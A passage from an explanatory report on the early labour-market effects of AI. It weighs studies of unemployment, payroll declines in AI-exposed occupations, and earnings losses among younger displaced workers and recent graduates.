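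*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. It also found none after adding people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. The two studies can both be right, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll data fell by only 2%, as growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones. A graduate who fails to become a junior programmer and manages a shop instead is employed but may earn less for years, a loss that neither the unemployment rate nor the Displaced Worker Supplement would capture.

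Mei suggested that younger people might find it easier to adjust to AI and called this "an encouraging sign", given the worry that AI would hit recent graduates hardest. This is consistent with the April finding that younger technology-displaced workers had about half the cumulative earnings losses. But Mei's younger group includes anyone under 35, which limits what the result can show about recent graduates, since a 34-year-old with ten years' experience is in a very different position. In the payroll study, the shortfall in the most exposed occupations is 18 points at ages 22 to 25, about 5 at 26 to 30 and 1 at 31 to 34. Chance could explain the last two.

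Less hiring could even make young people who lose their jobs appear more resilient. If employers hire fewer beginners and choose them more carefully, the young people who get jobs are stronger candidates than their predecessors. They would find new work faster after a layoff, while weaker candidates would be missing from the comparison because nobody had hired them.

Goldman had also reported on AI's effects on entry-level workers in August, two months before Mei's note. PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026) covers that report. The report, which Wilkins quotes, describes the effects on hiring as clearly visible but still "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

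Goldman cautioned that it was "still too early" to compare displaced workers on every dimension, such as education and geography. If the supplement keeps to its schedule, the next one will take place in January 2028 and cover job losses from 2025 to 2027, including those in May 2026, when AI-attributed layoffs peaked.
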